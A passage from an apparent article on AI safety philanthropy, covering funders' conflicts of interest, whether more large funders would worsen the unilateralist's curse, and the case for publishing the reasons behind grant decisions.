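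Funders can also have conflicts of interest. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic, and the OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI. A campaign that stopped these companies from building superintelligence could make those stakes worth much less. Alfour thinks the field's ties to AI companies have steered money away from groups like his, but he gives no example of a grant that was made or refused because of those ties. Open Philanthropy's staff once answered similar suspicions with a list of colleagues and grantees who had publicly criticized AI companies, though they picked the examples themselves.

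### More funders or more open decisions?

Lewars wants new donors to build a handful of large funders that could compete with Coefficient Giving. He runs a fund and an advisory firm for donors, and says readers should discount his argument accordingly. He admits that new funders would compete for the same few experienced grantmakers and might make worse decisions at first. They might also think much alike if they all hired from the same circle.

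His most serious worry is the unilateralist's curse, but he replies that there would probably be fewer than 15 large funders, which is much safer than hundreds. In the model from the earlier section, however, 15 funders are almost as dangerous as hundreds. The harmful project went ahead 13% of the time with one funder. It would go ahead 76% of the time with 15 funders deciding independently, and 82% of the time with hundreds.

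The stronger part of his reply is that multiple funders can discuss their assessments and talk each other out of mistakes, which a lone funder can't do. They could do this without voting on every grant, by agreeing to tell one another when they reject a project because they think it would do harm. Whoever is paying would still make the final decision.

Lewars suggests that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders could start a foundation, but these new funders' wealth would all depend on the same company. Even if they disagreed about interpretability research, they might all be reluctant to fund a campaign against Anthropic.

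More open funding decisions would help founders even if the number of funders stayed the same. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, complained that donors never told him what they expected for their money. He said if he had known, he might have turned down the work or changed the group's plans. He had previously run grant competitions for homelessness services, in which independent judges scored applications against published criteria and the results were public.

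Published criteria work best when success is easy to measure. A housing charity can count the apartments it provides, but an AI policy group scored on meetings and signatures would have good reason to collect as many as possible, whether or not they led to better laws. Funders could avoid this by publishing the reasons for their decisions instead of a score. A founder who learns that a grantmaker feared a backlash can change the plan or show why the fear is mistaken, and another funder can judge whether it agrees. Without an explanation, the founder may give up on a good project or take a dangerous one, unchanged, to the next funder.
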